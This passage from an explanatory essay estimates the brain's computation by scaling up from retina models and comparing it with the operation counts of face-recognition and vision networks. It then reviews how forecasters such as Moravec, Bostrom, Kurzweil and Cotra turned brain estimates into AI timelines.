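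| Synapses | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

Moravec's retina figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain, and the newer models give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are built differently, and preferred to scale by neuron count. The scaling factor based on neuron count depends on whether the count includes the retina's roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells, which far outnumber its other neurons.

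Scaling by synapses gives the highest totals because the retina has only about ten synapses per neuron, compared with 1,000 or more in the brain as a whole. Carlsmith could not trace the source of the retina's synapse count. This method is likely to overestimate the brain's total because a retinal synapse probably does more work per second than a typical synapse in the brain. Many retinal cells release chemicals continuously, while a typical synapse in the brain receives a spike about once a second or less.

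Scaling by energy use takes activity into account and gives a factor of 4,000, which is within the range of 2,500 to 7,800 calculated above from the size of the eyeball. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the energy figure relies on Sarpeshkar's estimate of the retina's size. Halving that size would double the energy factor to 8,000. A factor of several thousand still seems better supported than Moravec's 100,000.

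Any of these factors could give a wrong estimate if the retina is not typical of the brain. Its circuits probably change less with experience, and its neurons have fewer connections. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that feedback might be the trickiest difference. Signals in the retina travel mostly forwards, whereas areas of the cortex send many signals back to each other, so spike timing there may matter to within a millisecond. Updating a model every millisecond instead of every 10 milliseconds would take ten times as much computation.

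The retina may also be more computationally dense than average brain tissue, as Moravec argued, because good vision is so important for survival. If so, scaling up from it would overestimate the brain's total. The retina researcher Markus Meister said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019) that the retina is not particularly simple and probably has a hundred types of cell. He was sympathetic to scaling up from it to get an upper limit for the brain. Chichilnisky also considered the retina a reasonable starting point for theories about the brain, but acknowledged that he was biased as a retina expert.

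### Reproducing spikes or doing the job

The newer estimates for the retina are roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's. They involve more operations for each output and more frequent updates.

| Model | Operations per output, per update | Updates per second | Total per second for the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 100 | 10 | 10⁹ |
| Convolutional network, 2,500 cells | 9 × 10⁴ | 100 | 9 × 10¹² |
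| Recurrent network, one cell | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

Each prediction takes about a thousand times as many operations as one of Moravec's detections, and the models make predictions 10 to 120 times as often. The two newer estimates differ tenfold almost entirely because they use different time-steps.

Some of the extra computation comes from how the researchers built the networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained the convolutional network's first layer as a stack of seven small filters, then merged them into one large filter. Running the small filters one after another would give the same output with about 25 million FLOP per update instead of 187 million, and would cut the whole network's computation by a factor of more than five.

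A different design might save more computation. Baccus estimated that a model of the whole retina would need roughly one simple unit per cell. If the model performed one multiplication and one addition for each of a billion synapses every 10 milliseconds, it would need 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's lower figure. Nobody has shown that such a model would be accurate enough. However, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) found in *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits* that two-stage models with only thousands of parameters predicted spikes 53% better than the classic one-stage model. Their stimuli were random patterns, which are easier to model than natural scenes.

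Predicting spikes is also harder than detecting edges. An edge detector only has to signal that an edge is present, while a model of a ganglion cell also has to reproduce how strongly the cell fires and when, including any quirks that don't affect what the person sees. Moravec estimated the computation needed for efficient programs to do the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons, not to reproduce each neuron's firing. His brain estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

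Using spikes as the standard lets researchers test a model without knowing everything the retina does. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a model would capture everything the retina communicates if it predicted each cell's responses as well as the cell's own repeated responses do, and also reproduced the correlations between cells. A list of the retina's functions may leave some out, as Moravec's did. An artificial retina also has to send signals that the rest of the patient's brain can use.

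But most spike models fall short of that standard, and their scores don't show which errors matter. Baccus gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. This mistake might hardly affect the model's correlation with the real cell, but it could be fatal to the animal. Conversely, Chichilnisky pointed out that a person might not notice some of a model's errors.

The main argument for using function as the standard is that a machine can see without reproducing a retina's spikes. Meister told Open Philanthropy that he expected AI systems with human abilities to need less computation than scaling up from the retina suggests, partly because reliable silicon chips don't need the brain's redundant neurons.

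A network that predicts spikes well may not work the way the retina does. Virgili and Marre describe a network that reproduced the burst after a missing flash. Its structure suggested that the burst came from combining several types of excitatory input, but later work found that the timing depended on an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use. Counting the network's operations therefore doesn't measure how many the retina performs.

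Function is the better standard for judging how much computation is enough for perception, but it is harder to apply because nobody has a complete list of what the cortex needs from the retina. Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ instructions per second is probably too low to cover all of those needs, and 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is probably more than they require. Carlsmith found it surprising that the functions Moravec left out could account for such a large gap, and treated the newer models as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

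### Applying the method to a face

The same method can estimate the computation needed to detect a face. The worked estimate for that task assumed a billion neurons with 10¹³ synapses, active for 0.15 seconds. The brain regions involved have about 10 times as many neurons as the retina and 10,000 times as many synapses.

| Starting point | Scaled by neurons | Scaled by synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate | 1.5 × 10⁹ instructions | 1.5 × 10¹² instructions |
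| Convolutional network | 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| Recurrent network | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The results span eight orders of magnitude, more than twice the width of the 95% interval for the estimate based on synaptic events. Scaling by synapses instead of neurons multiplies the result by 1,000, and starting from a spike model instead of Moravec's detectors multiplies it by 10,000 to 100,000. Moravec's figure scaled by synapses equals the central case of 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP only by coincidence.

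## What machine vision spends on the same task

Anyone who knows an artificial network's design can count its operations exactly, because most image networks perform the same operations for every picture. The count provides a check on the brain-based figures if the network does the task as well as a person.

### Counting a network's operations

ResNet-152, Microsoft's 152-layer network of 2015, takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer applies 64 filters, and each filter covers 7 by 7 pixels at a time, which takes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 multiplications. The filters move two pixels at a time, so they stop at 112 by 112 positions:

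147 × 112 × 112 × 64 ≈ 118 million multiplications

With the additions, the layer takes 236 million FLOP.

The layer has only 9,408 weights but uses each one 12,544 times. The brain can't reuse a synapse across the visual field, so a piece of cortex wired like this layer would need 118 million synapses. The number of multiplications is therefore a better measure than the number of weights for comparing a network's size with a brain's.

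Nearly all the other layers come in 50 blocks of three. A typical block works on a grid of 14 by 14 positions. Its first layer reduces 1,024 values at each position to 256, its second applies 256 filters to patches of 3 by 3 positions, and its third expands the result to 1,024 values again:

(1,024 × 256 + 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 + 256 × 1,024) × 14 × 14 ≈ 218 million multiplications

Each of the other blocks takes about the same number of multiplications, so all 50 take 10.9 billion. The first layer and a few connections between grids of different sizes bring the total to 11.3 billion. Each multiplication comes with an addition, which makes 2.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. People often give the figure for ResNet-152 as about 10¹⁰ FLOP because they count a multiplication and its addition as one operation.

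### The cost of identifying a face

Patrick Grother runs face-recognition tests at NIST, the US standards institute, and his slides *Face Recognition* (2026) describe how these systems work. A system first finds the face in a photograph and aligns it. A network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. The system compares two templates and reports a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

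Making the template takes most of the computation. A common full-size network for this is a 100-layer relative of ResNet-152, which researchers often train with ArcFace. The network turns a cropped face image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers. Its 49 blocks need about 231 million multiplications each, and the remaining layers bring the total to about 12 billion, or 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP when the matching additions are counted.

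MobileFaceNet, which Sheng Chen and colleagues designed for phones in 2018, needs only about 4.4 × 10⁸ FLOP. It saves computation by splitting a layer in two. An ordinary layer with 256 inputs and 256 filters of 3 by 3 needs 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 multiplications at each position. Filtering each input separately in one layer and mixing the results in a second needs 3 × 3 × 256 + 256 × 256 = 67,840, almost nine times fewer.

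Companies keep their commercial systems' designs secret, but NIST measures how long the systems take to run. In *NIST Symposium*, Grother, Ngan and Watson compared one system that made a template in 0.5 seconds with another that took 1.4 seconds. If each ran on a processor core that performed 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a template would take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ to 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The assumed speed could be wrong by a factor of a few, but the result suggests that commercial systems use about as much computation as the ArcFace network or slightly more.

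Comparing templates takes little computation. With 512 numbers per template, comparing one face with 12 million others takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, half as much as making the template. A study that Carlsmith cites found that people know about 5,000 faces on average, and comparing a template with that many takes only 5 million FLOP.

General-purpose vision models can cost much more. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, produces a description of an image that other programs can use to classify it, outline its objects or estimate their distance. The largest version has 6.7 billion weights. It divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches and applies nearly all the weights to each:

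256 × 6.7 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP

The table counts two FLOP for each multiplication and its addition, so some figures are twice the published ones.

| Network | Task | FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet, 2018 | Identify a cropped face | 4.4 × 10⁸ |
| EfficientNet-B2, 2019 | Choose among 1,000 categories | 2 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-152, 2015 | Choose among 1,000 categories | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
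| 100-layer ArcFace network, 2019 | Identify a cropped face | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| EfficientDet-D7, 2020 | Find and label several objects in a scene | 6.5 × 10¹¹ |
| DINOv3, largest version, 2025 | Describe an image for many uses | 3.4 × 10¹² |

### Machines and people at matching faces

In 2018, the best face recognition algorithm was about as good as professional examiners. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of photographs and asked how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The participants included examiners, who prepare evidence for courts, as well as reviewers and super-recognisers. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes reviewers as specialists who make quicker decisions, for example on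 visa applications, and super-recognisers as people with a natural talent for faces.

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing one person received a higher rating than a randomly chosen pair showing two different people. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Group or algorithm | Score (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Best algorithm of 2017 | 0.96 |
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 |
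| Face reviewers | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Algorithm of 2016 | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Algorithm of 2015 | 0.68 |

The specialists had up to three months and could use their own tools, so their scores don't measure recognition at a glance. At the worked estimate's assumed rate of 10¹³ synaptic events per second in the visual areas, ten minutes of study would take 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, 3,000 times as many as a recognition in 0.2 seconds. The algorithm matched the specialists with one pass over each photograph.

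Later tests also found large differences between people. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers judged 97% of pairs of faces correctly, examiners 90% and students 82%. Another test imitated the work of passport officers, who check a list of similar faces that software has picked out. The super-recognisers scored 76%, the examiners 69% and the students 46%. Only seven super-recognisers took part, and their lead over the examiners was not statistically significant in either test.

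NIST's tests are far larger. Grother and colleagues tracked the systems of one developer, Rank One Computing. In 2017 its software missed 28% of true matches when the threshold allowed one false match in a million comparisons. By 2023 it missed less than 0.2%. In searches of 1.6 million people, its misses fell from 31% in 2018 to less than 0.3% in 2023, with false alarms in 1% of searches. A test with 20 pairs could not measure error rates this small in people, so we can't tell from these results exactly how far ahead the machines are.

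By 2026 NIST was testing searches among 12 million people. Grother states that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new one is unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, from photographs that included a full profile and one taken 17 years later.

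The latest progress has been mainly on harder photographs. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) found that accuracy on police mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's search tests and had cut its visa-to-border errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but it didn't give the error rates. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps between companies were narrowing. In September, a little-known American company, TrueSight Laboratories, rose close to the top of the search rankings (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

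Comparisons with older results need some care because NIST suspended its tests in July 2025 to install new computers and datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Some apparent mistakes also come from the data. Grother notes that some people appear in mugshot collections under two identities, so correctly matching their photographs can look like a false match.

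### Where machines lead and where people do

Machines are better than people at comparing photographs of strangers, especially when the photographs are reasonably clear and there are many candidates. MobileFaceNet, a small network, was right on 99.55% of pairs in a standard test that uses easy news photographs. In 2009 Neeraj Kumar and colleagues found that people scored 97.5% on the same test when they saw only the cropped faces. People still scored 94% when the face was covered and they saw only the hair, clothes and background, so they can learn a lot from information that a face network never receives.

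Machines can also recognize briefly shown objects more accurately than people. In a 2018 experiment cited by Carlsmith, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures of objects for 200 milliseconds. Networks beat people by over 5 percentage points on pictures like those in the networks' training data, but people generally did better than the networks when the researchers altered the pictures.

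In 2025, people were still better than machines at recognizing objects in some degraded pictures. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of objects into fragments and asked 50 people and more than 1,000 models to identify the objects. People remained accurate with few fragments, while most models did little better than guessing. Only models trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy.

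Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result in *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*. Children as young as three could identify objects from sparse or broken outlines shown for 100 milliseconds. The only models that matched the children had trained on more examples of objects than a child could ever see. In both studies, people's clearest advantage was needing less experience, and the best models were closing the gap in accuracy.

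Machine face recognition has other weaknesses. Grother lists the remaining causes of missed matches as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, childhood and injury. Identical twins often produce false matches, and tiny images can too. One slide shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a different person. But NIST didn't test people on the same photographs, so these failures don't show that people would do better, though they might with a friend's face, which they have seen in many conditions.

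A system's error rate also differs between groups. Grother reports that for one algorithm with a single worldwide threshold, false-match rates for men aged 20 to 35 ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences remained in September.

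According to Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research*, forensic examiners can often identify someone from one or two features, and they like to start with the ears.

### Explaining the gap in cost

The worked estimate for identifying a face was 2 × 10¹² FLOP. The ArcFace network needs about 80 times less, and MobileFaceNet about 4,500 times less. The brain regions in the estimate have about 800 times as many synapses as ArcFace has multiplications. The FLOP ratio is only about 80 because about a fifth of those synapses receive a spike during the task, and the estimate counts one FLOP per spike, compared with two per multiplication in the network.

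The network uses far fewer operations than the brain but more serial steps. It has 100 layers, while the brain's first response passes through about 10 to 15 stages.

One explanation for the gap is that the network does less. It receives a face that another program has already found, cropped and aligned. A person looking at a friend also sees where the friend is standing, what they are doing and whether they look pleased. Finding objects in a whole scene with EfficientDet-D7 before identifying the face would raise the machine's total to about 7 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a third of the brain's. But EfficientDet-D7 is a general detector, and a program that only had to find faces would need much less computation.

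Wallis (2013), in *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, argues that people recognise faces with the same kind of learning system they use for other objects, but with far more practice. This could explain why people find it hard to judge the top half of a face separately from the bottom half, or to recognise a face upside down. If Wallis is right, the brain recognises faces with a general-purpose system, which is a reason to compare it with a general vision model. The largest DINOv3 model is one such model, and it uses 1.7 times as many operations as the estimate for the brain.

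The comparison shows that the gap depends heavily on which network we choose. General vision may require less than the 3.4 × 10¹² FLOP that the largest DINOv3 model uses, and Meta also trained much smaller versions.

Another explanation is that many of the brain's neurons are redundant. If neurons make independent errors, averaging 80 of them reduces the error by a factor of √80, or about nine, and a computer might need only one unit in their place. Redundancy on this scale could account for the whole gap between the brain and the ArcFace network, but nobody has shown that the brain averages over groups of this size. Neurons also tend to share some of their errors, which averaging does not remove.

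Recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) don't settle the matter. Carlsmith cites a study by Cadena and colleagues of 307 neurons in monkeys, in which the picture could explain more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, which would support the idea of redundancy. But other experiments found that V1 activity in mice also reflects the animal's movements and position in a maze, so what looks like noise in a vision experiment may be part of another task.

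The brain estimate may also reflect the brain's activity rather than the computation the task requires. Its 95% interval, adjusted to 0.2 seconds, runs from about 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The ArcFace network uses about a quarter of the lower bound, so a moderate error in the formula could remove the gap. In an extreme example from Carlsmith, multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head uses a great many spikes, but a computer needs one FLOP. Recognising objects should be a fairer comparison, because evolution shaped the brain for it.

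The machine's count is also flawed because it includes multiplications by zero, which event counting would skip. One chip company estimated that 50 to 98% of a network's multiplications are wasted this way. Leaving them out would reduce the machine's count by a factor of 2 to 50 and widen the gap.

The narrower task is the best-supported explanation, because the computation a network needs rises steeply when it has to do more than label one cropped picture. Redundancy probably contributes too, but measuring its effect would require a network that did everything the same brain regions do, and nobody has built one.

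### Carlsmith's scaling from the visual cortex

If a network does the work of part of the visual cortex, the computation it uses can also be the basis for a whole-brain estimate. Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, which names the main object in a photograph about as accurately as a person when each gets five guesses. He uses 10⁹ FLOP per image and assumes ten images per second, which gives 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

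He then needs two more numbers. One is the share of the brain's capacity that goes to this kind of task. The other is how much larger the network would have to be to perform it as well as a person:

whole-brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × increase needed ÷ share of the brain

He estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons and V1 has 0.3 to 3%.

| Case | Part used for the task | Share of the brain | Increase needed | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
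|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of visual cortex | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of visual cortex | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The tenfold increase accounts for the eye having a million output fibres, while a typical network has about 150,000 input values. The hundredfold increase is roughly the extra computation needed by BiT-L, a network that performs better on unfamiliar photographs. Carlsmith says he pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air" and calls all these inputs "very made-up".

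The weakest premise is that the network does what the chosen part of the brain does, though some evidence supports it. Like V1, image networks contain units that respond to edges at particular angles. A model that Cadena and colleagues built on an image-recognition network explained 51.6% of the variation in V1 firing that was due to the picture. Other researchers reached about 50% for the monkey's temporal lobe.

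These percentages sound higher than they are, because they leave out the variation that the picture can't explain. In the half of the V1 neurons that responded reliably enough, the picture explained about 28% of the variation on average. Carlsmith combines the three numbers:

½ × 28% × 50% = 7%

This is higher than the 1% he uses for the middle and high cases, but it doesn't show that those cases are too high, because explained variation doesn't measure the share of work. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Open Philanthropy that knowing something as trivial as whether a computer was on could explain half the variation in its transistors. A network could also predict a neuron's response without doing the work the brain uses that response for.

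The network leaves out much of what the visual cortex does. V1 can fill in missing parts of a moving pattern, and its neurons keep learning, while a typical image network does neither. Kate Storrs, who studies vision, told Open Philanthropy that naming the main object is a tiny part of seeing, which also involves understanding a three-dimensional space that a person can move through. Carlsmith compares estimating the network's share of the visual cortex's work to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and there may be no correct percentage.

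A more general network only partly solves this problem. At ten images per second, the largest DINOv3 model needs 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If it could replace the whole visual cortex, which has 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, scaling up by neuron count would give 3.4 × 10¹⁴ to 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. If it could replace only a hundredth of the visual cortex, both estimates would be 100 times higher. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so this method can't narrow Carlsmith's range for the brain. Carlsmith gives the method less weight than his estimate from synapses and spikes.

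### Drexler's comparison

The engineer Eric Drexler used similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) to argue that about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's basic capacity. Carlsmith reports two of them. Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which turns speech into text, needed about 10⁹ FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker, and Drexler assumed that this task takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity. Google's translation system needed about 10¹¹ FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, a task he assumed takes 1% of the brain's activity.

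| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Share at which the brain would need 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² | 0.0001% |
| Translation | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ | 0.01% |

Drexler's conclusion leaves a large margin for error. Even if his assumed share of the brain were 1,000 times too high for speech recognition and 100 times too high for translation, neither comparison would imply more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A speech share 1,000 times smaller would be 0.0001% of the brain. It is hard to believe that people turn sound into words with that little, since by neuron count it is only 86,000 neurons, fewer than lie beneath one square millimetre of cortex.

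The comparison also requires the machine to match people at the task, and both systems were weaker than a skilled person in difficult conditions. Large language models now translate better. A model that applies 100 billion weights to each of 80 word fragments, 40 in the original sentence and 40 in the translation, uses 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per sentence. Dividing by Drexler's share of 1% gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, slightly more than his limit. But a language model can also write essays and computer programs, so it should correspond to more than 1% of the brain, which would lower the result.

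A more serious problem is the choice of tasks. Engineers tend to start by automating tasks that need little computation, so the tasks available for comparison in 2019 probably needed less than the rest of what the brain does. Scaling up from them assumes that planning a journey or learning to cook takes no more computation per neuron than transcribing speech. Carlsmith's method has the same bias, though his factors of 10 to 1,000 partly allow for it.

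## How AI forecasters have used the numbers

Forecasters turn a brain estimate into a date in three steps. They estimate the brain's operations per second, extend the trend in computer prices, and find the year in which a machine that fast becomes affordable:

date = starting year + log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available) × doubling time

Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS and thought that humanlike machines would make economic sense only once that much computing power cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so the speed available at that price had to double 26.6 times (the base-2 logarithm of 100 million). Computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months in the 1980s and seemed to be doubling every 12 months by the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, the slower rate gives 2030 and the faster one 2017, and Moravec forecast the 2020s.

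### The hardware forecasts and their record

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom applied the same method to supercomputers. The fastest one in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, so reaching his brain estimate of 10¹⁷ would take 16 doublings. If each doubling took 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach that speed between about 2014 and 2022.

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005) uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain, a thousandth of his upper limit. He expected that speed to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he got from such prices to 2045, his date for the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life. By the early 2030s, the world would spend $10¹² a year on computing, and each $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations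 per second. That spending would add 10²⁶ calculations per second each year, as much as ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much. Kurzweil also expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | 2020s | Roughly on time |
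| Bostrom | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2014 to 2022 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer | 2023 | Late |

How cheap machines compare with the forecasts depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its advertised peak for 4-bit numbers is 1.8 × 10¹⁵, assuming that the chip can skip half the multiplications. Moravec's figure lies between these two speeds. Kurzweil's is about 180 times the 32-bit speed and nearly 6 times the 4-bit peak, so the hardware he predicted was late by either measure.

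These forecasters expected computers to match human abilities as well as the brain's speed. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. But none could do all office work, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists running a business among the tasks AI still struggled with. The leading systems also run in data centres, not on $1,000 computers.

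Moravec expected some abilities to arrive later than the hardware. He compared human skills to a landscape that rising water slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water would take another half century to cover the peaks, which puts full human performance nearer 2048 than 2025.

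### How far an error moves the date

A large error in the estimate of the brain's computation causes a much smaller error in the forecast date. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so it moves the date by 3.32 times the period in which the price of computation halves. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the dates for its two ends are about 13.3 halving periods apart.

| Prices halve every | Shift for a tenfold error | Shift across Carlsmith's range |
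|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.8 years | 11 years |
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| 18 months | 5.0 years | 20 years |
| 2.5 years | 8.3 years | 33 years |

The first row shows the rate implied by Kurzweil's dates, with the price falling from $1,000 to one cent in 14 years, a factor of 100,000. If he had used his upper limit of 10¹⁹ calculations per second, his date for the $1,000 machine would have moved from 2023 to about 2031.

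Forecasters could therefore admit that their estimates of the brain's computation might be far off and still give a fairly narrow range of dates, as long as computing prices fell quickly. At the slowest rate of decline in the table, uncertainty about the brain is enough to make that range a generation wide.

### Hardware without software

A computer as fast as a brain does nothing useful without a suitable program. Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue, that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power people can buy, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. Knowledge tends to grow, so the hardware requirement falls over time, but nobody knows where it started or how fast it is falling.

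Moravec had replied to the general objection in 1998 by arguing that computing power determines the pace of AI research. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. He thought this explained the field's slow progress. After 1990 the power available to a typical AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs for reading text and recognising speech improved quickly.

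He gave several examples of software advances that followed faster hardware. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and versions that could learn unusual typefaces appeared at 100 MIPS. Chess programs went from beginner level to world champion in forty years. This took a handful of good ideas, but also a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could explore.

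These examples show that too little computing power can hold back a program, but not that enough of it will produce a capable one. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imagined Moravec argues that if blind evolution could build a mind with a certain amount of computation, engineers should be able to build one with the same amount. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of spiders.

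Later history supports Moravec more than that answer suggests. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* notes that researchers had proposed many of modern AI's methods decades earlier, but that the methods became competitive only with more computing power. But most of that computing power went into training, which a forecast based on the brain's operations per second leaves out.

### Running a system and training it

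Training an artificial network can take vastly more computation than using it once. Microsoft's researchers trained ResNet-152 by showing it about 150 million images, counting repeats. Each takes about three times as much computation as classifying an image, because the program also has to work out how to adjust every weight:

1.5 × 10⁸ × 3 × 2.3 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about a billion times the usual figure of 10¹⁰ for classifying one image, or half a billion times if multiplications and additions count separately in both cases.

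Running a language model can take less computation than Moravec estimated for a brain. A model that applies 100 billion weights to each word fragment, and produces 50 fragments per second, uses about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a tenth of his figure. If the computation needed to run it were the only limit, such a model could have existed long before the 2020s.

Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, and then copy the results into every robot. If the robot's computer matched his estimate for the brain, the supercomputer would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. This is close to the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for training PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. However, he based his forecast date on the price of the robot's computer rather than the price of the supercomputer.

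### From a brain estimate to a training estimate

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much it would cost to train a single transformative AI (TAI) model and when someone could afford to do it. Such a model would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ for the model, to allow for the state of network design in 2020. From the ratio of computation to weights in existing networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, or parameters. Her formula for training was

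training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K and α determine how many pieces of training data a model of that size needs. H, the effective horizon, is the length of each piece in seconds of human experience. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The horizon might be minutes or less for learning to answer customer calls and years for learning to plan a career.

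With a horizon of 30 seconds and an assumed one piece of data per parameter, the formula gives

10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10³² FLOP

At human speed, this training would take about 300 million years. Cotra was more uncertain about the horizon than about any other part of the model, so she considered three ranges for it. She also considered three other ways to relate training to biology. Epoch AI summarises all six approaches.

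| Anchor | Basis for the training estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
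| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

Even the lifetime anchor adjusts the biological estimate upward. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years performs 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. One reason for the adjustment was that human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. Another was that existing AI systems had already used nearly 10²⁴ FLOP without having a transformative effect.

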